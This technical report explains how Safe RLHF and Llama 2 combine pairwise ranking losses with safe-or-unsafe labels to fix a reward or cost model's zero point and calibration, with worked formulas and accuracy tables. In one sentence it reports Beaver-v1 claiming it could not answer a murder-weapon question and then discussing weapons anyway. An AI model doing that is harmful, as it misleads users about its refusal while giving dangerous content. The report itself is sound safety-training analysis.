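# Combining ranking losses with safe-or-unsafe classification in reward models

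## Why comparisons alone cannot say what is acceptable

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model, called the policy, writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some developers train a separate reward model for harm, called a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) built the best-known cost model in *Safe RLHF*.

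Raters can judge harm by choosing the more harmful of two responses to the same prompt, or by deciding whether a single response is safe. The raters who worked for Dai and colleagues did both, first labelling each response as safe or unsafe and then ranking the responses. They had to rank a pair even when both responses were safe or both were unsafe.

Most reward models learn from comparisons alone. This is reasonable because, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, people find it far easier to state a preference between two answers than to give either one a calibrated score. A combined loss also uses safe-or-unsafe labels. It has a ranking term for pairs and a classification term that pushes each response's score above or below zero according to its label, in the hope that the sign of the score will show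 whether the response is safe. A ranking term alone cannot give the sign this meaning, as its formula shows.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Comparison training usually rests on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $C(x,y)$ for the harm score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model assumes that the chance of a rater calling $y_1$ the more harmful response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

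$$P(y_1 \text{ more harmful than } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If $y_h$ is the response that the rater called more harmful and $y_l$ is the other one, the ranking loss is

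$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_h) - C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A pair that the network orders correctly with a gap of 3 adds about 0.05 to the loss, and a pair it orders incorrectly with the same gap adds about 3.05.

Now take any function $f$ of the prompt and add it to every score, so that $C'(x,y) = C(x,y) + f(x)$. Then

$$C'(x,y_1) - C'(x,y_2) = C(x,y_1) + f(x) - C(x,y_2) - f(x) = C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)$$

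and the loss is exactly what it was before. Adding one constant to every score is the special case in which $f$ has the same value for all prompts. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the general version and concludes that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt separately. Collecting more comparisons does not help. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* examines the ideal case, in which some set of scores reproduces the raters' choice probabilities perfectly, and even there *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds the scores unique only up to an additive constant.

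A small example shows what information comparisons lose. Suppose one prompt asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Both answers are harmless, but the second leaves out the advice to test the cleaner on a hidden patch. Another prompt asks how to make a toxic gas at home, and both answers are dangerous. The first names the ingredients, and the second also gives quantities. For each prompt, 73 per cent of raters call the second answer more harmful. The table shows three ways of scoring the four answers.

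| Answer | Scoring A | Scoring B | Scoring C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine stain, with the patch test | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Wine stain, without the patch test | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Toxic gas, ingredients only | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Toxic gas, ingredients and quantities | 3 | 1 | −2 |

Every gap is 1, so the three scorings have exactly the same ranking loss. Scoring A puts zero where most people would want it. Scoring C puts the carpet advice on the harmful side and the gas recipe on the safe side, yet it also fits every comparison in the data. Asking raters to compare answers across prompts would rule out scoring C, since they would presumably call the gas recipe worse than the carpet advice. But one constant would still be free, because adding 10 to every score under scoring A would fit all the comparisons as well as before and put all four answers above zero.

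### When the missing zero matters

Ordinary RLHF does not need a reward with a meaningful zero, because the policy only chooses among responses to the same prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy. The standard objective rewards high scores and penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model before RLHF. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty, and then rescales the results so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Adding an offset $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies the values for all responses to a prompt by the same factor,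 which the rescaling removes.

Many pipelines set a zero point for convenience. Rafailov and colleagues describe the common practice of shifting rewards so that they average zero for each prompt, which makes training steadier. A reward of zero then means that a response is about as good as the average response to that prompt in the data. If every sampled response is dangerous, a reward of zero doesn't mean that a response is safe.

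Problems arise when someone compares a score with a fixed number. A filter that blocks every response with a harm score above zero does this, and so does a training constraint that keeps the policy's average cost below zero, the use Dai and colleagues intended. Decisions that pool responses from different prompts have a related problem, because the per-prompt offsets can shift the scores of all responses to a prompt up or down the common scale.

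Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much those offsets can matter, using helpfulness instead of harm. They had six published reward models each score four responses to each of 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses from 0 to 4. For each model, they kept the top-scoring 30 per cent of all responses, regardless of prompt. The kept responses had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score on a separate batch of responses to the same prompt. This shifted all the scores for a prompt by the same amount, so the ranking within each prompt did not change. When they selected the top 30 per cent again, between 23 and 50 per cent of the kept responses were replaced, and the average rating fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

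The result confirms that a change that does not affect the ranking loss can substantially alter decisions. It also shows that the original offsets carried useful information, even in the three models trained only on pairwise preferences, where removing them led to a loss of 0.15 to 0.33 points. A plausible explanation is that one network scores all prompts with the same weights, so features that mark a better answer within one prompt also raise the scores of prompts where all the answers are good. But the loss does not enforce this, and a prompt's overall score level can drift from raters' judgments. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset where average human ratings hardly differ between prompts, differences between prompts still accounted for 34 to 64 per cent of the variance in the same six models' scores.

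### Correct order, a correct zero and calibrated probabilities

People who call a harm score "accurate" may mean any of three things.

- **Correct order**: the more harmful response gets the higher score.
- **A correctly placed zero point**: responses that raters label unsafe score above zero, and responses that they label safe score below it.
- **Calibration**: predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the network gives a large group of responses a 70 per cent chance of the label "unsafe", raters should label about 70 per cent of that group unsafe.

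Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, writes calibration as $P(\text{label} = 1 \mid \text{prediction} = p) = p$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1. For a cost model, the natural prediction is $\sigma(C(x,y))$, the logistic function of a single score. This is easy to confuse with the Bradley-Terry probability, which applies the same function to the difference between two scores. Comparisons can train the Bradley-Terry probability, but they leave $\sigma(C(x,y))$ free to take any value between 0 and 1, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the differences.

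The next table has four invented responses, each judged by many raters. The second column gives the share who said "unsafe", and the remaining columns give the scores from three invented cost models, with $\sigma(C)$ in brackets.

| Response | Raters saying "unsafe" | Shifted model | Overconfident model | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 1 (73%) | −5 (1%) | −2.2 (10%) |
| Q | 30% | 2 (88%) | −4 (2%) | −0.85 (30%) |
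| R | 70% | 4 (98%) | 4 (98%) | 0.85 (70%) |
| S | 90% | 5 (99%) | 5 (99%) | 2.2 (90%) |

All three models rank the responses correctly. The shifted model scores every response above zero, so a filter at zero would block all four, including one that nine in ten raters accept. With the overconfident model, a filter at zero agrees with the majority of raters, but the model's probabilities are badly wrong. It gives response Q a 2 per cent chance of the label "unsafe", when the true share is 30 per cent. A developer who used these probabilities to block anything that more than a fifth of raters would object to would let response Q through.

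This report uses three summary statistics repeatedly. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Expected calibration error is computed by sorting predictions into bins, taking the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed share of unsafe labels, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction equal the overall share of positive cases. It is the weakest level in a four-level hierarchy that Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe for medical risk models in *Calibration*.

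If the majority verdict is the label, the area under the curve is 1 for all three imaginary models. This measure cannot detect a misplaced zero, because adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. Adding a different constant for each prompt can change it, since it pools responses from different prompts, but does not change ranking accuracy (the share of held-out pairs that a model orders as the raters did) as long as both responses in each pair answer the same prompt. Mean calibration detects the shifted model, whose average prediction is about 90 per cent against an actual share of 50 per cent. The overconfident model has no error on this measure, because its predictions are too low for P and Q and too high for R and S, and the errors cancel. With each response as its own bin, the expected calibration error is 0.40 for the shifted model, 0.19 for the overconfident one and zero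 for the calibrated one.

Calibration also does not guarantee correct ranking. A network that gave all four responses a score of 0 would predict 50 per cent for each, which equals the overall share, but it could not tell S from P. Roitman makes the same point with a spam filter that predicts the base rate for every email.

Real reward models can also be better at ranking responses within a prompt but worse at selecting them across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched pairs of small reward models on HelpSteer ratings, with and without a loss term that ties each prompt's average score to its average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the version without the term ordered slightly more within-prompt pairs correctly, 76.1 per cent against 75.3. But when each version picked the top 30 per cent of responses across prompts, the average rating of its picks was 0.12 points lower,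 and the gap went the same way for all five training seeds. A developer who looked only at ranking accuracy would have chosen the worse model for selecting responses across prompts.

A starker case comes from medicine, where Van Calster and colleagues discuss two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Other researchers had tested both on two million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an area under the curve of 0.776 compared with 0.771, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. At the usual treatment threshold of 20 per cent, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

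### What the labels measure

A cost model is calibrated against the verdicts of a particular group of raters who apply a particular rule. In Dai and colleagues' data, a response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. These include terrorism and child abuse. They also include non-violent unethical conduct, such as lying, and "Controversial Topics, Politics", which covers discussion of divisive topics or political ideologies.

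To find raters, a data firm started with about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who passed a screening test by matching the researchers' own answers at least 90 per cent of the time. The research team then checked at least a tenth of every batch of labels and accepted the batch only if agreement reached 90 per cent. So the raters were not a sample of the public, and their verdicts largely reflect the researchers' reading of the rule.

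Even so, the raters agreed on safety only 66.53 per cent of the time. The two figures seem inconsistent, because any two raters who each match the same answer key on 90 per cent of yes-or-no labels must match each other on at least 80 per cent. Perhaps the reviewers accepted any defensible verdict on close cases, or the agreement figure also reflects the harmlessness rankings. Either way, raters disagreed often enough that a calibrated cost model ought to give many responses a probability well away from 0 and 1.

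A network can predict raters' verdicts very well and still be wrong about what is acceptable, because raters may share a habit that they would not defend on reflection. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives the example of a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley-Terry scores can fit this preference perfectly, even though careful deliberation would produce a different judgment. Safe-or-unsafe labels can have the same problem. If raters mark down technical-sounding answers regardless of content, a calibrated model will predict those lower ratings.

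The rule can also be wrong when raters apply it correctly. Suppose a cost model gives a fair summary of the abortion debate a 90 per cent chance of being labelled "unsafe", and nine in ten raters would label it that way because it falls under the category for controversial topics. The prediction is accurate, but many people would still say that a language model should be able to write the summary, because they disagree with the list of categories. If the developer then dropped that category, the model would be badly calibrated on political questions, even though its weights and its scores for the same responses had not changed.

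## The Safe RLHF cost model step by step

Dai and colleagues released Safe RLHF in October 2023 and presented it at ICLR 2024. They trained a language model in three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that could give both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt. In each round, they first sampled new responses from the current model and had raters judge them. They used these judgments to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then trained the language model against both. The three rounds produced the language models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

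### From responses to labelled pairs

The team collected three to six different responses to each prompt. Raters labelled each response for safety under the 14-category rule, then ranked the responses once by harmlessness and once by helpfulness. The safety label covers the question and answer together, so refusing a dangerous request counts as safe.

The harmlessness judgments yield one comparison for every pair of responses, so $k$ responses give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons. Six responses, for example, give 15. Each record in the harm dataset holds a prompt, two responses, a safety label for each response, and the raters' judgment of which response is more harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help becoming a serial killer. Response A refuses and response B starts giving advice. The record labels A safe and B unsafe, and marks B as the more harmful response.

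In most pairs, unlike this one, both responses have the same label. The counts below come from the conference version of the paper by Dai and colleagues. The last column follows from those counts and includes each response once for every pair it belongs to.

| Round | Both safe | One safe, one unsafe | Both unsafe | Labels that are "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,811 | 4,837 | 13,687 | 49% |
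| 2 | 18,786 | 5,398 | 6,339 | 70% |
| 3 | 27,639 | 3,688 | 1,973 | 89% |

The share of safe responses rose because later rounds used responses from models that had already been through safety training. Mixed pairs, with one safe and one unsafe response, never made up more than 18 per cent of the data.

Dai and colleagues took their annotation scheme from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier dataset by the same group. In that dataset, the raters who ranked responses could see the safety labels from the first stage and had to rank every safe response as less harmful than every unsafe one. If they thought a label was wrong, they could flag it for the research team. If Dai and colleagues kept the ordering rule, rankings give the cost model new information only when both responses are safe or both are unsafe, because the labels already determine the order of a mixed pair.

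BeaverTails also helps to explain the low agreement rate of 66.53 per cent that Dai and colleagues report for safety. In the larger version of BeaverTails, raters agreed on 81.68 per cent of safety labels but on only 60.91 per cent of harmlessness rankings. Dai and colleagues report the safety figure alongside 69.00 per cent for helpfulness, which their raters ranked but did not label. Both figures therefore probably measure agreement on rankings, and raters probably agreed on more than 66.53 per cent of the safety labels. Even so, *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting safety checks to different policies, interprets the 81.68 per cent agreement in BeaverTails as a sign that a substantial share of the responses are borderline.

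### The combined loss

Let $s$ be +1 for a response that raters labelled unsafe and −1 for one that they labelled safe. With $y_h$ (the more harmful response) and $y_l$ as before, the loss is

$$L_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_h) - C(x,y_l)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_h\,C(x,y_h)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The first expectation is the ranking loss and the second is the classification term. For an unsafe response, the classification term contributes $-\log\sigma(C)$, which is small when the cost is well above zero. For a safe response it contributes $-\log\sigma(-C)$, which is small when the cost is well below zero.

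Dai and colleagues write $y_w$ where the formula above has $y_h$. In most work on RLHF, the "w" stands for "win" and marks the response that raters preferred, but in the harm dataset it marks the more harmful response. In the serial killer example, $y_w$ is the response that gives advice. Anyone who implements the formula with the usual meaning of "w" will train the ranking term backwards.

Neither part of the loss has a coefficient, so their balance depends on how often the formula counts each judgment. Each pair of responses adds one ranking term and two label terms, so the ratio of label terms to ranking terms is always two to one. For example, a prompt with six responses has 15 pairs, which give 15 ranking terms and 30 label terms, so the formula counts each of the six labels five times. If the loss counted each label only once, the same prompt would have 6 label terms against 15 ranking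 terms, and the rankings would have much more influence. Repeated counting also magnifies mistakes, since one wrong label on one of the six responses enters the loss five times.

### Labels as comparisons with a virtual response

Dai and colleagues justify adding the two parts together by treating each label as a comparison. Suppose that every prompt has a virtual response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and set its cost to zero. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability that a real response $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$:

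$$P(y \text{ more harmful than } y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(C(x,y) - C(x,y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big)$$

A rater who labels $y$ unsafe has in effect called it more harmful than $y_0$, so training should make this probability high. A rater who labels $y$ safe has called $y_0$ the more harmful one, and the probability of that verdict is

$$P(y_0 \text{ more harmful than } y \mid x) = \sigma\big(0 - C(x,y)\big) = \sigma\big(-C(x,y)\big)$$

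Both expressions equal $\sigma(s\,C(x,y))$, which appears in the classification term. Each record therefore contains three comparisons, one between the two real responses and one between each real response and $y_0$. The combined loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on all three. Nobody has to write the virtual response, because the formula uses only its cost. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues call the result a "modified BT Model".

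Because the virtual response $y_0$ has a fixed cost of zero, adding an offset to the costs of all the real responses to a prompt changes their comparisons with $y_0$. In the carpet and toxic gas example from the previous section, scoring A put the carpet advice below zero and the gas recipes above it. Scoring C did the reverse but had the same ranking loss. If raters label the carpet answers safe and the gas answers unsafe, the four label terms add up to 0.35 for scoring A and 10.35 for scoring C.

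Often, however, all of a prompt's responses have the same label, and then the labels limit the offset from one side only. Both carpet answers are safe, for example, so subtracting 5 from each of their scores would lower the loss a little further. The labels show only which side of zero the scores belong on. The main thing that keeps such scores from drifting is that the network uses the same weights for every prompt.

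The derivation also assumes that choosing between two responses is as noisy as judging one response against the boundary. Under this assumption, 73 per cent of raters should label a response with a cost of 1 "unsafe", and 73 per cent should also call it more harmful than a response with a cost of 0. If that were true, and if the network fitted the data perfectly, $\sigma(C)$ would be a calibrated probability that a rater labels the response unsafe. The BeaverTails agreement rates give some reason to doubt the assumption, since raters were much more consistent about labels than about rankings. But the two rates cover different sets of judgments, and many of the ranked pairs may have been very close.

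### How each term moves the scores

During training, each term pushes a score up or down, and the size of the push is the derivative of that term with respect to the score. The ranking term raises the cost of the more harmful response and lowers the cost of the other by the same amount, $\sigma(C(x,y_l) - C(x,y_h))$, which is the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. The classification term lowers the cost of a safe response by $\sigma(C)$, the predicted probability of "unsafe", and raises the cost of an unsafe response by $\sigma(-C)$, the predicted probability of "safe". All of these pushes fade as the model becomes confident in the right answer. Their directions depend on the labels in the pair:

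| Pair | Cost of the more harmful response | Cost of the less harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | Ranking term up, classification term down | Both terms down |
| One safe, one unsafe | Both terms up | Both terms down |
| Both unsafe | Both terms up | Ranking term down, classification term up |

The middle row assumes that raters ranked the unsafe response as more harmful. In such pairs, the ranking and classification terms always push each response's cost in the same direction. When both responses are safe or both are unsafe, the two terms push one response's cost in the same direction but push in opposite directions on the cost of the response nearer the boundary between safe and unsafe.

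Partway through training, the carpet answer without the patch test might have a cost of 0.5 and the one with it a cost of −1.5. The order is right, but the first answer's cost should be below zero. The gap is 2, so the ranking term pushes the costs apart with a strength of $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$. The classification term pushes the first cost down with a strength of $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$ and the second down with a strength of $\sigma(-1.5) = 0.18$.

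| Answer | Cost before | Ranking term | Classification term | Total | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the patch test | 0.5 | +0.12 | −0.62 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| With the patch test | −1.5 | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.30 | −1.80 |

The final column shows what the costs would be after a step of size 1 if training could move the two scores directly. The first answer lands almost exactly on the boundary, and the gap between the answers shrinks from 2 to 1.8. The step corrects a misplaced score but slightly reduces the model's confidence in an order it already had right. In practice, training changes the network's weights rather than the scores, so a real step would also move the scores of other responses.

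### The network and the squared-score penalty

Each cost model begins as LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta with seven billion parameters. Dai and colleagues replaced its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number, the cost. The new layer started with random weights, and the rest of the network started with LLaMA's pretrained weights. The researchers trained each model for two passes through the data.

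Dai and colleagues do not specify whether the new layer has a bias, a constant that the layer adds to every output. A bias would let the network set its zero point directly. The ranking loss could not train the bias, so its value would depend almost entirely on the labels. A network without a bias can still shift all its scores, but only through features it computes from the text.

The full training loss also includes a penalty on large scores, $\mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)^2\big]$. The coefficient $\mu$ was 0 in the first round and 0.01 in the second and third. Dai and colleagues say that the penalty helps the model generalise and makes training more stable. Without the penalty, a network that already has every sign and order right could also keep lowering the combined loss just by scaling up all its scores.

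If every rater would call a response unsafe, and the ranking term is ignored, the loss without the penalty keeps falling as the cost rises towards infinity. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the loss is lowest when the cost is about 3.4, which gives a 97 per cent probability of the label "unsafe". The penalty therefore limits how confident the model becomes. But the limit depends on the coefficient, which the developers did not set by checking predicted probabilities against raters' verdicts.

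The team added the same penalty to the helpfulness reward model, where it has a different effect. That model is trained only on rankings, so only the penalty in its loss depends on the overall level of the scores. The penalty favours scores centred on zero, so a reward of zero means something like an average answer. If a cost model had a strong enough penalty and too few safe-or-unsafe labels, a cost of zero would also start to mean something like an average answer.

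### Test accuracy over three rounds

Dai and colleagues measured each cost model's ranking accuracy and its classification accuracy, which is the share of held-out labels that match the sign of the cost. They also trained a "unified" cost model on data from all three rounds and used it to compare language models, not to train them. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common label. This figure assumes that the test data had the same mix of labels as the round's full dataset, which the paper does not confirm.

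| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Classification accuracy | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 85.8% |
| Always the more common label | 51% | 70% | 89% | – |

The first-round accuracy is impressive because guessing would have been right only about half the time. The third-round accuracy, 85.9 per cent, is much harder to interpret. A rule that called every response safe might have scored 89 per cent without catching any unsafe ones. The accuracy figure does not show how many unsafe responses the cost model caught. If 89 per cent of the responses were safe, the model could have scored 85.9 per cent by catching every unsafe response and wrongly flagging about a sixth of the safe ones, or by catching no unsafe responses and wrongly flagging a small share of the safe ones.

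In an experiment reported in the conference version, Dai and colleagues trained a model on the first round's harmlessness rankings alone. Its ranking accuracy was 69.5 per cent, and the sign of its score matched 55.4 per cent of the safe-or-unsafe labels. Adding the classification term raised label accuracy by 40 points and ranking accuracy by 5. Low label accuracy with a threshold of zero is expected from a model trained only on comparisons, but Dai and colleagues also conclude from a plot of the scores that no other threshold would have worked. If so, the scores were not merely shifted by a constant, which would be consistent with offsets that vary between prompts. But they do not report the accuracy at the best threshold or the area under the ROC curve, either of which would have settled the question.

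They suggest that learning the labels also made the model better at ranking. Much of the five-point gain may come from mixed pairs, whose order follows from their labels. About 15 per cent of first-round pairs were mixed. If the ranking-only model ordered 70 per cent of those correctly and the cost model 97 per cent, that alone would add about four points. So the model may have learned little about which of two unsafe responses is worse. Separate accuracies for mixed and same-label pairs would show whether it did, but the paper gives only the totals.

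Classification accuracy fell by 11 points after the first round, although the growing majority of safe responses should have made high accuracy easier to reach. This was probably because the remaining unsafe responses were harder to recognise. In the first round, the language model learned to avoid responses that the cost model scored as high-cost, so blatantly harmful answers became rare. Many of the remaining unsafe responses were presumably ones that the cost model had missed. For example, when asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 said that it could not answer and then discussed which weapons a killer might choose. The prompts also changed. Before the second and third rounds, researchers looked for prompts that would get harmful answers out of the latest model, adding 464 in the second round and 636 in the third.

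The penalty on large scores also began in the second round, so it may have contributed to the fall. This seems less likely, because the penalty pulls both positive and negative scores towards zero and should rarely change their signs.

The first-round figure may also have been unusually high. If two raters each give the more common verdict on a response with probability $q$, they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. The 81.68 per cent agreement in BeaverTails implies that $q$ is about 0.90, so no model could match a single rater's labels much more than 90 per cent of the time. A score of 95.6 per cent suggests that the first-round labels were cleaner than those in BeaverTails, perhaps because of the research team's checks, or that the test was easier than it looks. For instance, if the team split the data by pair rather than by prompt, some test responses and their labels would also have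 appeared in the training data. Running the first-round cost model on second-round responses would help to distinguish these explanations, but Dai and colleagues report no such test.

The two accuracies also don't measure calibration. Multiplying every cost by ten would leave both unchanged, but would raise a predicted probability of 73 per cent to 99.995 per cent. The first-round model may well have been overconfident, since it was trained without a penalty to limit its scores, and the plots of its test scores use an axis from −20 to 20. A cost of 5 means a predicted probability above 99 per cent, yet the model gave about one response in 23 a cost with the wrong sign. The published results don't show whether these errors had large or small scores, so we can't tell whether the model was overconfident.

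### Use of the recipe since 2023

The same group used the method again in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024; conference version July 2025), training new cost models on responses from newer Llama-based models. Their dataset has 265,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs, 19 harm categories instead of 14, and three levels of severity. They describe the loss as a pairwise comparison loss with added classification terms, but their printed formula contains only the classification terms. The omission is probably a mistake, because they later say the cost model learned from a pairwise ranking loss.

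Other researchers still treated the design as the usual starting point in October 2025. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), published that month, contrasts its own cost model, which learns only from harmful-or-harmless labels, with "standard safe RLHF methods" that need comparisons of harmfulness. The data was also still in use in February 2026, when *CourtGuard* analysed BeaverTails labels. The unified cost model can be downloaded under a non-commercial licence, according to the model card for PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*. These are signs of use in research, but they do not show that any company has trained a commercial language model with the combined loss. The Beaver results also come from seven-billion-parameter models that Dai and colleagues already considered dated when they published.

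## Other ways to add an absolute term

In July 2023, three months before Safe RLHF, Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a larger system that also combined comparisons with safety labels. It is a family of language models with up to 70 billion parameters. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes training Llama 2-Chat against two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Unlike a cost model, the safety reward model gives safer responses higher scores.

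### Llama 2's auxiliary safety loss

Meta's raters wrote prompts that they thought would draw out unsafe behaviour, then chose the safer of two responses. They also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18 per cent of pairs the preferred response was safe and the other was not, in 47 per cent both were safe, and in 35 per cent both were unsafe. Meta excluded pairs in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so the labels never contradicted the rankings.

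The main training objective was the ranking loss. To this Touvron and colleagues added an "auxiliary safety loss" that teaches the model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. They give no formula or weight for it. But they pass each score through the logistic function and use 0.5 as the threshold, which corresponds to a raw score of zero. The most natural reading is therefore a classification term like the one in Safe RLHF, with the signs reversed. If $R$ is the raw safety score and $z$ is +1 for a safe response and −1 for an unsafe one, the term would be

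$$L_{\text{aux}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(z\,R(x,y)\big)\big]$$

They tested the model with and without the auxiliary loss. The last row shows recall, the share of unsafe responses that scored below 0.5.

| Result on Meta's safety test set | Without auxiliary loss | With auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Ranking accuracy, one safe and one unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
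| Ranking accuracy, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Ranking accuracy, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Recall of unsafe responses | 73.0% | 90.4% |

Ranking accuracy rose by less than a point, while the share of unsafe responses that the model missed fell from 27 to under 10 per cent. Without the auxiliary loss, the model already ranked the safe response above the unsafe one in 93 per cent of mixed pairs, but nothing in its training required the unsafe one to score below 0.5. In Meta's data, about four in five unsafe responses came from pairs where both were unsafe, and the order of such a pair doesn't show whether either response falls below a threshold. This suggests that the labels mainly moved scores relative to the threshold and did little to improve the model's ranking.

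The recall of 90.4 per cent does not show that the new scores were calibrated, or even that the threshold was better placed. Touvron and colleagues do not report how many safe responses scored below 0.5, with or without the auxiliary loss. A model that scored 90.4 per cent of all responses below 0.5 at random would have the same recall.

Lowering every score by the same amount could also produce the gain in recall. Suppose the raw scores of safe and unsafe responses follow two bell curves with the same spread, and the original model wrongly flags 20 per cent of safe responses. Lowering every score by about 0.7 standard deviations would raise recall from 73.0 to 90.4 per cent without changing any rankings, but it would also raise the share of safe responses wrongly flagged to 44 per cent.

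For policy training, the researchers used a stricter threshold, treating a response as unsafe if it scored below 0.15. At that threshold the model caught 55 per cent of unsafe responses, and 89 per cent of the responses it flagged were unsafe. The pair proportions imply that 44 per cent of responses in the dataset were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the model wrongly flagged only about 5 per cent of safe responses.

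The 89 per cent figure is consistent with calibration. If the score is the probability that a response is safe, fewer than 15 per cent of the responses below 0.15 should be safe, and the actual share was 11 per cent. But if most of them scored around 0.01, only about 1 per cent should have been safe, and the model was badly overconfident. Checking this requires the average score of the flagged responses, which the paper does not give.

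The same figures give a rough test of the 0.5 threshold if they describe the version with the auxiliary loss. This seems likely, since the final safety reward model has the same average ranking accuracy of 64.5 per cent. Moving the threshold from 0.15 to 0.5 catches a further 35 per cent of unsafe responses. If the model were calibrated, between 15 and 50 per cent of all responses scored between those thresholds would be safe, and the false-alarm rate at 0.5 would be between 10 and 33 per cent. A higher rate would mean that the auxiliary loss had pushed scores down too far.

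Touvron and colleagues call their reward models "well calibrated", meaning that the average reward score rose with the quality ratings that three raters gave each response on a seven-point scale. This is useful evidence that scores are at least partly comparable across prompts, which comparisons alone do not guarantee. The helpfulness model showed the same pattern without the safety loss. Similarly, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski later found that models trained only on comparisons had learned partly informative offsets. However, the pattern does not show that the scores give accurate probabilities of a safety label, because the ratings measured quality and the average score would still rise with them if every score were too low.

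### Choosing how much the labels count

Safe RLHF gives each label term the same weight as each ranking term. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, turned that choice into an adjustable number. They extended the method to models that read images as well as text, and they multiplied the classification term by a coefficient $k$:

$$L_C = L_{\text{rank}} \;-\; k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_h\,C(x,y_h)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

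Setting $k$ to 1 gives the Safe RLHF loss, without its penalty on large scores. With $k$ at 0.5, the two label terms together have the same weight as the ranking term. With $k$ at 0, nothing fixes the zero point, and with a very large $k$ the cost model is almost purely a classifier. Ji and colleagues do not report which value they used and did not compare different values. Training cost models with several values of $k$ would have shown how much ranking accuracy, if any, a developer loses for each gain in label accuracy.

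They did report both accuracies for different amounts of training data.

| Training pairs | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 54.5% | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.9% | 79.7% | 80.4% |
| Label accuracy | 66.1% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 89.7% |

The researchers do not say what share of the test responses were unsafe, but their results for a separate safety classifier on the same dataset imply about 63 per cent. If the cost model was tested on a similar mix, its 66.1 per cent label accuracy with 5,000 pairs was barely better than calling every response unsafe. At 10,000 pairs, ranking and label accuracy were both about 22 points higher, and after that neither improved much. So the model seems to have learned to rank and to classify at the same time, perhaps because the same features of a response help with both. One would expect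 this while the model is learning the obvious cases, but it is weaker evidence about close cases, where the choice of $k$ should matter most.

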